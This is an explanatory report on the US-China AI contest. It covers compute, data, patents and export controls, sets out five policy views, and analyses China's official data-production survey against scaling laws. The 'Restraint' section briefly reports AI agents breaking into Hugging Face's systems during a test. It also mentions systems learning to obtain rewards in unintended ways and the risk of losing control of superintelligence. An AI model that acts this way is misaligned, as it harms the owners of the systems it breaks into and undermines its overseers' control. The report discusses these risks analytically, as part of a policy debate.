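# China's position in data, electronics and AI research, and what it means for the geopolitics of advanced AI

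## What is being compared, and in what units

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), and for about a decade governments, companies and researchers have argued over which of them is ahead. China installs far more industrial robots than any other country, publishes more AI papers and receives more AI patents, and by its own government's count it produces more than a quarter of the world's data. The United States has more of the advanced chips, far more private investment and the strongest models. Which of these advantages matters most has practical consequences for policy. The US government restricts the sale of AI chips to China because it considers chips decisive, and if it is wrong, American firms are giving up sales for little return.

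Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things, or counting the same thing in units that don't match.

### What goes into an AI system

Today's AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reduces their ingredients to computing power, data and algorithms. Algorithms spread easily because researchers publish many of them, so national comparisons usually look at the people who invent them instead. Adding the money and electricity that AI requires makes five inputs: compute, data, research talent, capital and energy.

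Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips, a widely used design from the American company Nvidia, that would supply the same processing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at about 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

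The bit length of the numbers used in a benchmark can change which country appears to be ahead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Chinese machine, LineShine, ranked first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2026. That list ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which physics simulations need. AI developers mostly use shorter, less precise numbers, which AI chips process many times faster, so first place on the list is weak evidence about AI compute.

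Data is measured in zettabytes. A zettabyte is 10^21 bytes, or a billion terabytes. National figures normally refer to data production, meaning everything that people and machines generate in a year, most of which is never stored. These totals count a terabyte of car-park video the same as a terabyte of physics textbooks. Raw data also usually needs labelling and curation before a model can learn from it effectively, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

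Research talent has no agreed unit. Some studies count papers or patents and others count people, but the head counts are incomplete. Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki, the company that supplied the figures, identifies talent only outside China. Analysts measure capital in dollars, usually of private investment, which excludes Chinese state spending. They measure energy in gigawatts, either of generating capacity or of the power that data centres can draw.

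Deployment means using AI in firms, machines and public services, as distinct from developing stronger models. A country can do a lot of one and little of the other.

That is possible because the inputs have different sources. A large population with many devices generates data whether or not anybody plans to train a model on it. Electricity supply depends on what a country has built over decades. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes virtually all of the leading AI chips, so neither country fully controls its own supply, and the United States has used its influence over the supply chain to limit what China can buy. Deployment needs firms that are willing to change how they work and a model good enough for the job, which somebody else may have trained.

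*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) combines scores on seven dimensions into a single total for each country, 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China. China leads only on Social Impact, which covers the spread of AI through daily life and, in the paper's discussion, industrial robots. The totals depend on weights that Li and Yin chose. Social Impact counts for 10 per cent; if it counted for about 31 per cent, with the other weights reduced in proportion, the two countries would tie. Policy and Governance accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point gap, largely because Li and Yin judge American AI governance more mature. It is odd to add that judgement to scores for chips and models as if they all measured the same kind of thing.

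### Training, running and copying a model

Developers train a model by having a computer adjust a network of numbers, called weights or parameters, over billions or trillions of examples until the outputs improve. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

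Running a model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but Stanford HAI reports that serving a widely used model can, within months, use more energy than training it did. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per answer because they work through intermediate steps first. A shortage of chips therefore hurts deployment as well as development.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A model can lose the label within months as more capable models are released.

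An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. The developer can't recall it afterwards. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests over the internet.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". It costs far less than training from scratch, and it can work even on a closed teacher because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can't directly advance the frontier, because somebody has to build the teacher first, though it can spread existing capabilities. A country that is short of chips can use distillation and other people's open-weight models to get more capability than would be expected from its own compute.

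### Three traps in national comparisons

China's lead over the United States in AI patents is much larger in total than per person. Stanford HAI counts about 98,000 AI patents for China in 2024 and about 16,000 for the United States, a ratio of roughly six to one. Per 100,000 inhabitants, the figures are 6.95 and 4.68, or about one and a half to one, and South Korea is ahead of both with 14.31. Totals are the better guide to how much a country can use in a contest with another country, while per-person figures better show how far something has spread through a society. A country of 1.4 billion people may own more of some device than any other country and still have low device penetration, the share of people or households that have one.

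Volume is also a poor guide to quality. China's 98,000 AI patents made up 74 per cent of the world's grants in 2024. Yet Chinese patents receive only about 30 per cent of the citations that later patents make to AI patents, while American patents, with 12 per cent of the grants, receive 52 per cent. Analysts often treat citations as a sign of influence, but they are a rough one because inventors tend to cite work from their own country. The age of the patents also explains part of the contrast. The citation figures cover patents from 2010 to 2024, the American share of grants was as high as 43 per cent in 2015, and those older patents have had ten years to collect citations. The quality gap is therefore probably real but smaller than the two percentages suggest.

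Official counts and independent estimates have different weaknesses. China's claim to more than a quarter of the world's data relies on its government's count of the country's data, which outsiders can't easily check. The share also depends on a world total, which no government can survey. Independent estimates avoid the conflict of interest, but they can depend on researchers' judgement and change as records are added. Stanford HAI's survey takes its count of "notable" AI models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects them by hand. Li and Yin, using the survey's 2025 edition, give 40 American models for 2024. The 2026 edition gives 50 for 2025 but still reports a fall from the year before, because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, which has raised the 2024 count. Comparing the figures from the two editions would therefore wrongly suggest growth.

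### How the argument moved from data to chips

China's State Council, its cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, China was to catch up with the world's leading level by 2020 and make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025. The English versions differ on the goal for 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, quote it as becoming the "world's primary AI innovation center", while *Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives it as becoming "one of the major" centres. Only the first version sets a goal of first place. Triolo and Goodrich stress that Chinese technology companies had put a great deal of money and time into AI well before the state set targets.

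In the late 2010s, many people said that data would decide the contest. In a September 2018 speech, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee likened China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). Others doubted this early on. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the think tank MacroPolo, argued in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* that people misjudge China's data because of the size of its population. He compared data to labour, where the quality and structure of a workforce matter as much as its size.

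CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* raised another objection, which had more influence on policy. It argued that data and algorithms got enormous attention in Washington while compute got almost none, because people treated compute as a commodity that would always be available.

That changed in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. BIS writes and enforces export controls, which forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as the point when American policy began to directly target the compute behind frontier AI, with further restrictions in 2023 and 2024. Most of the argument since then has been about how many chips China has, how many it can make, and whether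 it can do without them.

Data remains a focus of Chinese policy. The National Data Administration, which began work in 2023, coordinates data policy and publishes the official figures for how much data China produces.

Companies do most of the development on both sides. The main American laboratories are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu). By Epoch's count, Alibaba released more notable models in 2025 than any organisation except OpenAI and Google. Among chip designers, Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its Chinese competitor Huawei supplies a small but growing share.

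### Who leads on what

The United States is ahead in models, which all these inputs feed into. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cites independent evaluations from 2026 that place China's leading systems months behind the strongest closed American ones. The comparison of inputs is more mixed. Some of the entries below have little evidence behind them, especially the one for energy, which comes from *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a ten-year outlook for AI and its hardware. It says the United States substantially trails China in available power and warns of a shortage within five years.

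| | Who leads | Which way the gap is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States | Disputed; Huawei's share is small but growing |
| Data | China, by its own count | No agreed measure |
| Papers and patents | China on volume, United States on the most-cited work | Towards China |
| Research talent | Unclear | The United States attracts far fewer newcomers than it did |
| Private capital | United States | Nowhere near closing as of 2024 |
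| Energy | China | Towards China, on one forecast |
| Deployment | China in industrial robots, unclear elsewhere | Differs from one use to another |

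## The main views on China's position and how to respond to it

People who agree on who leads in chips, data and models still reach opposite conclusions about policy, because they disagree about which of these will matter most. Five views cover most of the debate. One group expects China's scale to put it ahead, and another expects American chips to keep it behind. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China. The Chinese government calls US chip restrictions containment and is building substitutes. Some researchers think the contest itself is the greatest danger.

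The scale and compute views are mainly forecasts of who will be ahead, while the trade, self-reliance and restraint views are mainly policies, so a person can combine a forecast from one camp with a policy from another.

### Scale decides

Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil, gave this view its best-known form in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). According to Fortune's review (2018), Lee thought AI was moving from an age of discovery, when brilliant researchers decided who led, to an age of implementation, when companies would put existing breakthroughs to use. If the important ideas are already public, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few geniuses, so the American lead in elite researchers loses much of its value. Data then matters most, and Lee thought China's advantage in data was overwhelming.

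Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020) sets out Kai-Fu Lee's two supporting premises: that Chinese entrepreneurs are much better than foreigners assume, and that the central government is determined to help them.

At a conference in November 2018, Lee put population first among China's advantages, Fortune (2018) reported. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reports that he predicted China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years. Eight years later, the strongest models are still American. That doesn't refute a forecast about business AI, but it counts against the premise about timing. Large language models became important after Lee wrote, and they left elite researchers a great deal to discover.

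The 2026 version of the view focuses on data from factories instead of consumers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the fullest case for it, describing two processes that feed each other. Ngor Luong is an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In the digital loop, most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge little for access. Developers around the world download the models, adapt them to particular jobs and upload the results, and the laboratories learn from one another's improvements. The physical loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer trains an open model further on data from its own production line and puts it to work. That work generates data that nobody could have collected from the web, which the firm uses to improve the model so it can take on harder work. Small models connect the loops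 because a firm can adapt one in days and run it on modest hardware.

Luong gives three reasons to think this will matter more than the contest over the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that developers may run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032, which would make private data more valuable. Researchers at Nvidia argue that small models can handle most of the routine work in AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. No other country combines open models, manufacturing and connected devices on China's scale. American export controls restrict the chips that developers use to train frontier models, so they do little to slow the physical loop.

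This is a better argument than Lee's because it doesn't require China to catch up at the frontier. China could stay months behind permanently and still gain more from AI in manufacturing. Some Chinese scientists go further and expect the physical loop to produce advances at the frontier too. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that language models must interact with the physical world to develop an evolving model of how it works. If he is right, developing the most capable systems will depend partly on robots and factories.

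The weakest step in the argument for a compounding Chinese advantage is the one from deployment back to better models. Luong's clearest example is a factory in Guangdong where data from cameras improved quality inspection and saved more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. That helps the factory, but a national advantage would compound only if the data also improved models elsewhere, and companies have good reasons not to share it. Luong also reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered", and that China's data security law limits what companies can share with one another.

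Luong also leaves open whether China chose this strategy or fell back on it for lack of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

There is also a dispute about whether China leads in deployment. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of a November 2026 article in that American journal, presents the case that the United States is ahead. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones and buy far more business software, which AI can be integrated into. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek's model found they had no information systems able to collect the data it needed, and many rural clinics still keep patient records on paper. On this account, deployment matters, as Lee and Luong argue,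 but it benefits the United States rather than China.

### Compute decides

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, responded with a case against such sales in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He argues that the compute developers use for a frontier training run has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, so a country needs very large numbers of very good chips to compete. China can't make them, because American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have held SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, to a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chips by producing more of them, but McGuire calculates that even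 on generous assumptions its output will remain a few per cent of Nvidia's.

McGuire's argument is strong because it grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If chips are the only American advantage, selling them to China in bulk gives up the whole lead. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

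McGuire also cites Huawei's public roadmap, which showed chips for 2026 with less processing power than its best chip of 2025. Companies don't usually announce plans for weaker products, and he suspects that SMIC is struggling to make the better chip in quantity. Huawei might also have sensibly chosen a weaker chip because it is easier to make, but that would still imply a limit on what SMIC can produce.

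The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, reaches a similar conclusion in *Why America Wins* by a different route. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. Yet its scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028, because American chips are spread over many companies. If Beijing pooled two-thirds of China's chips in one national project, that project would have 10 per cent of world compute, against 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. The leading American company would then have 1.5 to 2 times the compute of its Chinese rival, compared with a fivefold American lead at the national level.

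The group gives three reasons to doubt that China's researchers could make up the rest. Ideas leak between companies and countries, so neither side keeps an algorithmic advantage for long. If either has one now, it is probably the United States. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so the same shortage would limit what extra talent could achieve. When the group modelled a research workforce a thousand times larger, made up of AI systems as good as the best human researchers, progress sped up only 25 times. On that scale, it says, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

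The group's own figures don't show that talent is negligible. If a thousandfold increase in talent yields a 25-fold speed-up, and returns follow the same curve at every size, then a fourfold increase would yield a speed-up of about 1.9. This is roughly the size of the compute advantage that the group expects the leading American project to have. However, the model may behave differently at small scales, and the group doubts that China has a fourfold advantage in talent.

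The group expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast, in 2027 or 2028, before China would have its own supply of advanced chips. Its more important concession is that China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes in the 2030s, because it could be making good chips in quantity by then and already has the electricity. The group's argument is therefore that compute will decide the outcome if the explosion comes soon. McGuire's case doesn't depend on an explosion, but it does depend on SMIC remaining unable to make more advanced chips.

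Some of the best support comes from China. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 per cent. Tang, a founder of Z.ai, said that the gap in performance might be widening. Money.bg's *Китайската индустрия за изкуствен интелект изглежда неудържима срещу конкурентите*, a Bulgarian report that draws on CNN, quotes both. People who want more chips have some reason to stress the shortage, but Tang also had a reason not to talk his company down, because Z.ai sold shares to the public that same month.

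McGuire and the AI Futures Project both want the controls kept and enforced, but their aims differ. McGuire wants to preserve an American advantage over China. The AI Futures Project worries most about AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It would prefer that the two countries stopped racing and agreed on rules, but it supports strict controls as the best policy for a government that has decided to compete. It thinks a few hundred million dollars for enforcement would be enough to secure a comfortable American lead, which is very little compared with what companies spend on data centres.

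### Keep China buying American chips

Nvidia is the best-known advocate of selling to China and has the most to gain. According to McGuire, the company earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue there before the export controls. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred on Chinese chipmakers. His argument should be addressed on its merits, whatever Nvidia's motives are.

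Critics of export controls argue that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, and if American firms can't supply them, Huawei gets a large market without its strongest competitors. Sales pay for research, and customers' complaints show engineers what to fix, so Huawei's chips improve faster than they otherwise would. Developers also write their software for the chips they have. Once they have rewritten it for Huawei's, they have little reason to switch back, even if the United States later lifts the restrictions. American firms then lose revenue that would have paid for their own next generation of chips.

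The United States also loses leverage, and this part of the case should worry supporters of controls most. A threat to cut off supply works only on a customer who depends on the supplier. Every year of restrictions gives China more reason to end its dependence, so the United States may be using up an advantage it would need more in a crisis.

Some analysts outside the industry share parts of this view. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, published an essay in 2025 called *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He and several colleagues later visited a major AI conference in Shanghai, and their report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), describes an industry that is working around its shortage of compute through hardware, open models and data. Luong's paper contains similar evidence. Three Chinese provinces have offered to cut cloud companies'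 electricity bills by up to half, under a subsidy programme for data centres that often run on Chinese chips. Huawei has its own software, MindSpore, to replace the American tools that AI developers normally use.

China's earlier efforts to develop its own technology make it harder to establish that chip controls caused its push for domestic AI chips. China funded a replacement for Microsoft Windows in the early 2000s, and the State Council published its national AI plan five years before the first chip controls. Beijing would have wanted its own AI chips even without the controls, though they may have sped up its efforts. The argument for trade depends on how much they did so.

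McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough chips for the Chinese market at any price. If so, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's total supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip, because Huawei sells everything it can make anyway. The two sides also disagree about why China refused to allow imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States had approved. To someone who favours trade, the refusal suggests that China's dependence is already ending. McGuire thinks it is almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. But if Beijing has decided to stop relying on American suppliers, that also weakens Nvidia's argument, since sales can't preserve a dependence that China is determined to end.

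The H200 decision followed the trade argument in part. According to McGuire, officials acted partly because they feared Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. They approved the H200, an older chip, but refused to approve the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer design made for China.

### Beijing's stated view

The Chinese government's public position is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It set out this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, where it also opposed exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. The document doesn't name the United States, but it came a year after the first chip controls and is obviously aimed at the United States. On this view, a rule that denies a country the means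 to develop AI is containment, and adjusting its thresholds doesn't make it acceptable.

The practical conclusion is self-reliance, which would make sense even to someone who rejected the language of rights. The United States tightened its rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and loosened them in 2025. A Chinese official planning ten years ahead can't count on a supplier whose terms change with each administration. Even if American chips are better and cheaper, buying only those would leave Chinese industry exposed to the next policy change.

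In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, which sets targets for using AI in industry, science, public services and government. The draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Luong quotes, calls for using "high-value scenarios" to drive the "iterative upgrading" of models, an idea close to Luong's physical loop. The draft also calls for exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". Luong notes that Chinese documents use this term for broadly capable systems, without the comparison to human intelligence. In English it sounds like the human-level AI that American laboratories say they are building, so the translation can make the plan look more like a race than it is.

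On a visit to a technology park outside Beijing, Xi Jinping said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to Enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report. Economists quoted in the summary estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. One domestic reason for the spending is that China's population is shrinking and ageing, and the government wants machines to take over work that people are leaving. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a survey of policy in both countries, finds that their ambitions are comparable but that the central government plays a more active coordinating role in China.

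Beijing presents its open models to foreign audiences as a contribution to other countries' development. Premier Li Qiang said in the summer of 2025 that China's innovation was open and that the country was willing to share its technology. This is partly true, since anyone can download the models, but the openness is selective. Luong points out that Chinese developers benefit from improvements made worldwide, while China's data security law restricts the data that companies can send abroad.

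Official statements are evidence of what a government wants others to believe, and they leave things out. The park that Xi visited also displayed chips designed for nuclear missiles. American officials defend the export controls largely on military grounds, and China does not address those grounds if it talks only about development.

### Restraint

People who hold the last view reject the question of who is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) would endanger both countries in three ways.

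The United States could lose. Only one country can come first, and nothing guarantees which.

The race could also cause a war. States that fear falling behind may let machines make more military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so each side could believe it was stronger. A government that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues think a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed country is hard to imagine today, when most policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, but would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many AI chips and because the United States and China might fight over it anyway.

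The third danger is that people lose control of the technology. Developers train AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways that nobody wanted. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might be impossible to stop, whichever country built it. Racing raises this risk because developers can move faster by skipping safety work.

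Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended an American lead in 2024 by arguing that a country well ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety, whereas one with a close rival can't risk slowing down. Rendall and colleagues object that China might not wait passively while the United States pulls away, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home. They add that the argument assumes the leader would actually use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. This last objection is about a particular government and might not apply to the next one, so the concern about China's reaction is more lasting.

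Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They find little in its public words or conduct to suggest a drive to reach superintelligence first, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. This fits Lee's recent comments in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026) that Americans misunderstand what drives China's AI companies. A government racing in secret would look much the same from outside, however, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing in public. They warn that American talk of a race could start one.

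They doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last, partly because better algorithms will eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in modest steps towards shared safety research, beginning with Chinese experts attending international meetings. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. For the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

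One difficulty comes from their own warning that when many developers act independently, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. That is a good reason to want every developer to be careful, but it also means that one country can't remove the danger by holding back alone, and that shared safety research helps only if the least cautious developer uses it.

### The questions that divide them

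Much of this disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help with. The table shows which views depend on which answer.

| Question | Depend on a yes | Depend on a no | Can accept either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do data volume, devices and papers turn into AI capability? | Scale, Beijing | Compute | Trade, restraint |
| Will export controls limit China's compute for many years? | Compute | Trade, Beijing | Scale, restraint |
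| Do American models have a large and lasting lead? | Compute | Scale, in Lee's version | Trade, Beijing, restraint |
| Does a narrow gap make development less safe? | Compute, when the aim is time for safety | None | Scale, trade, Beijing, restraint |
| Can the two countries agree on anything useful about AI safety? | Restraint | None | Scale, compute, trade, Beijing |

People in the compute camp accept that data and talent have value, but they claim that neither can replace missing chips. Evidence that a developer had used better data to match a rival with much more compute would refute this claim, but evidence that more data improves a model would not.

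People on all sides of the debate over the controls mostly accept that China has fewer good chips today than it wants. They disagree about how long the shortage will last and what its consequences are. Beijing says both that the controls do harm and that China will overcome them, which is consistent if the harm is temporary. The case for trade depends on a similar forecast that China will overcome the controls. Luong's view is compatible even with lasting limits, as long as small models are good enough for factories.

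The size of the model gap tests the compute view more directly than any other. If the United States had a large lead in chips but only a small lead in models, that would need explaining. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might pool its chips, but this explanation works only if China has already done so. Other possibilities are that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently, that they copy American models by distillation, or that compute matters less than McGuire believes. These have very different implications for export controls. A large model gap would count against Lee's forecast, but Luong's argument would still hold as long as open Chinese models were good enough for industrial work.

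Aschenbrenner could be right that a wide lead gives the leading country time to be careful about safety, and Rendall and colleagues could also be right that the effort to obtain that lead pushes the other country to hurry. The best policy depends on which effect is larger and whether the leading country's government would use the extra time to be careful.

The restraint view depends most on whether the two governments can reach an agreement, though this need not be a treaty, since even one side publishing its safety research would help. Beijing's principles rule out any deal that would keep China in second place. An agreement to limit AI development would also need a way to verify compliance, so both governments would have to accept inspections of facilities they regard as vital to their security.

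## Does China's volume of data give it better AI?

China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data in 2025, 27.28 per cent more than the year before, according to its National Data Administration's annual survey, released in April 2026. Qiu's People's Daily article *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (2026) puts this at about 27.44 per cent of the world total. More than half of China's data came from system software and AI, which generated 26.92 zettabytes and overtook the internet of things (sensors, cameras and other connected devices) for the first time, according to the agency's head, Liu Liehong, cited in Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026).

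The volume of China's data almost certainly does not give it better language models, although Kai-Fu Lee's suggestion that data is like oil implies that China should be building better AI than anyone else. The stronger argument for a Chinese data advantage rests on a much smaller quantity of data, from factories and robots, that nobody can copy from the web.

### What the survey counts

The National Data Resource Statistical Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* defines data "production" to include data that people and machines copy, capture or consume, as well as data they create. A film that a million people stream therefore presumably adds a million films' worth of data to the total.

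Much of the figure comes from forms that companies fill in. The 2024 edition uses about 14,400 usable forms, 14,079 of them from firms. The working group sorted firms by size and scaled up each group's answers by the number of such firms in the country. It published neither the weights nor any margin of error. The sample may also over-represent firms with unusually large amounts of data. Under the National Data Administration's January 2025 survey rules, most companies outside the software industry report only if they have revenue above 100 million renminbi (about $15 million) and run their own data centre or private cloud. Scaling up from such firms would overstate the total unless the statisticians corrected for this bias.

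Devices raise a similar problem. On the forms, manufacturers and trade associations report how many units of a product are in use, how much data one unit produces per day at full load, and how many days a year it runs. If the agency multiplies these figures, its estimate will be roughly right for a security camera that records all day but far too high for a car driven for an hour a day.

The world total is even harder to check. China's share of 27.44 per cent implies that the world produced about 190 zettabytes, but the fullest English version of the official release, GMT8 Press' *National Data Resource Survey Report (2025) released*, gives no source for that total. It probably comes from the market research firm IDC, which publishes a yearly estimate using almost the same definition. If so, the share was calculated by dividing a survey result for China by another organisation's modelled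 estimate for the world.

China's total and the world total may use different definitions of a zettabyte. The working group says China produced 31.31 terabytes of data per person in 2024. Dividing its national total by the population gives 29.2 terabytes. The calculation matches the published figure only if each step from terabyte to zettabyte is 1,024 instead of 1,000, which makes a zettabyte 18 per cent larger than the usual one. If the world total uses ordinary zettabytes, the mismatch understates China's share, which would be about 32 per cent.

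There appears to be no public American figure for 2025 that counts data in the same way. IDC sells a regional analysis for $7,500, but the public listing shows no country totals. IDC's estimate for China in 2018 was about 7.6 zettabytes, around 0.7 more than for the United States, according to China Services Info's *China poised to lead world in data*. IDC also expected the American share of the world's data to fall from 21 per cent in 2018 to 17.5 per cent of 175 zettabytes in 2025, as BigDATAwire (2019) reported. That would be about 31 zettabytes, but it is a forecast made before the pandemic and generative AI, not a measurement.

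| | Data produced in 2025 | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| China, official survey | 52 zettabytes | 37 terabytes |
| Rest of the world, implied by China's share | 138 zettabytes | 20 terabytes |
| United States, IDC's 2019 forecast | 31 zettabytes | 90 terabytes |

China's per-person figure uses the end-2025 population of 1,404.89 million that Wang (2026) reports, and the others use rounded populations. China's figure is well above the average for everyone else, but that average includes many poor countries. If IDC's forecast was roughly right, an American produces more than twice as much data as a Chinese person, and China leads in total because it has four times as many people.

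National totals are also a poor guide to who can use the data. IDC assigns data to the country where the device is, whoever owns it, according to a white paper that RELAYTO hosts. Data that an American company creates and stores in a European data centre counts as European. American internet companies have users across most of the world, so they can learn from much more data than the American total.

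Little of this data is kept. In 2025 China produced nearly 30 times as much data as all its computing centres can store, CGTN reports. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) puts the total in storage at the end of the year, including files from earlier years and on people's own devices, at 2.53 zettabytes. That is less than 5 per cent of one year's output. The share kept is also small worldwide. IDC estimated that less than 2 per cent of the data created in 2020 survived into 2021, FutureCIO reported.

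Developers and users put only 199.48 exabytes through AI training and inference in 2025 (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte), equal to 0.4 per cent of the data China produced. Qiu also reports that Chinese AI services processed about 21,100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. At around four bytes each, that is 84 petabytes, or about three millionths of the 26.92 zettabytes that officials attribute to system software and AI. Nearly all of that category must be something other than chatbot text, perhaps system logs, generated video and copies, but the published accounts don't break it down.

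### Why more data helps less and less

Developers train large language models on tens of trillions of tokens. At four bytes each, that is on the order of 100 terabytes, which would fit on a handful of large hard drives. China generates about 500 million times that much data each year.

This ratio doesn't settle the matter, because even a tiny useful fraction of 52 zettabytes would be a lot of text. What matters is how much a model improves when its developer adds more. Researchers estimate this with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs:

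L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A, B, a and b are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

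In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, the model-size term is about 0.034 and the data term about 0.069, giving a total loss of 1.79. Doubling the data lowers the data term to 0.057, which reduces the total by 0.7 per cent. Ten times as much data reduces it by less than 2 per cent. This example goes far beyond the experiments used to estimate the constants, and later researchers who refitted the same results got somewhat different ones. Small reductions in loss can also make a noticeable difference to what a model can do. But whatever the exact constants, each further doubling of the data reduces the loss by less than the one before.

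Training the same model on ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as much processing power, so a developer that is short of chips can't make much use of extra text. A developer with plenty of chips, by contrast, can make up for some missing data by having models attempt problems with checkable answers and training on the successful attempts.

The formula also assumes the new data resembles the old in kind and quality. A zettabyte of car-park video adds nothing to D for a model that writes code, and a thousandth copy of the same web page adds almost nothing. Developers therefore discard much of the text they collect.

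### The kinds of training data

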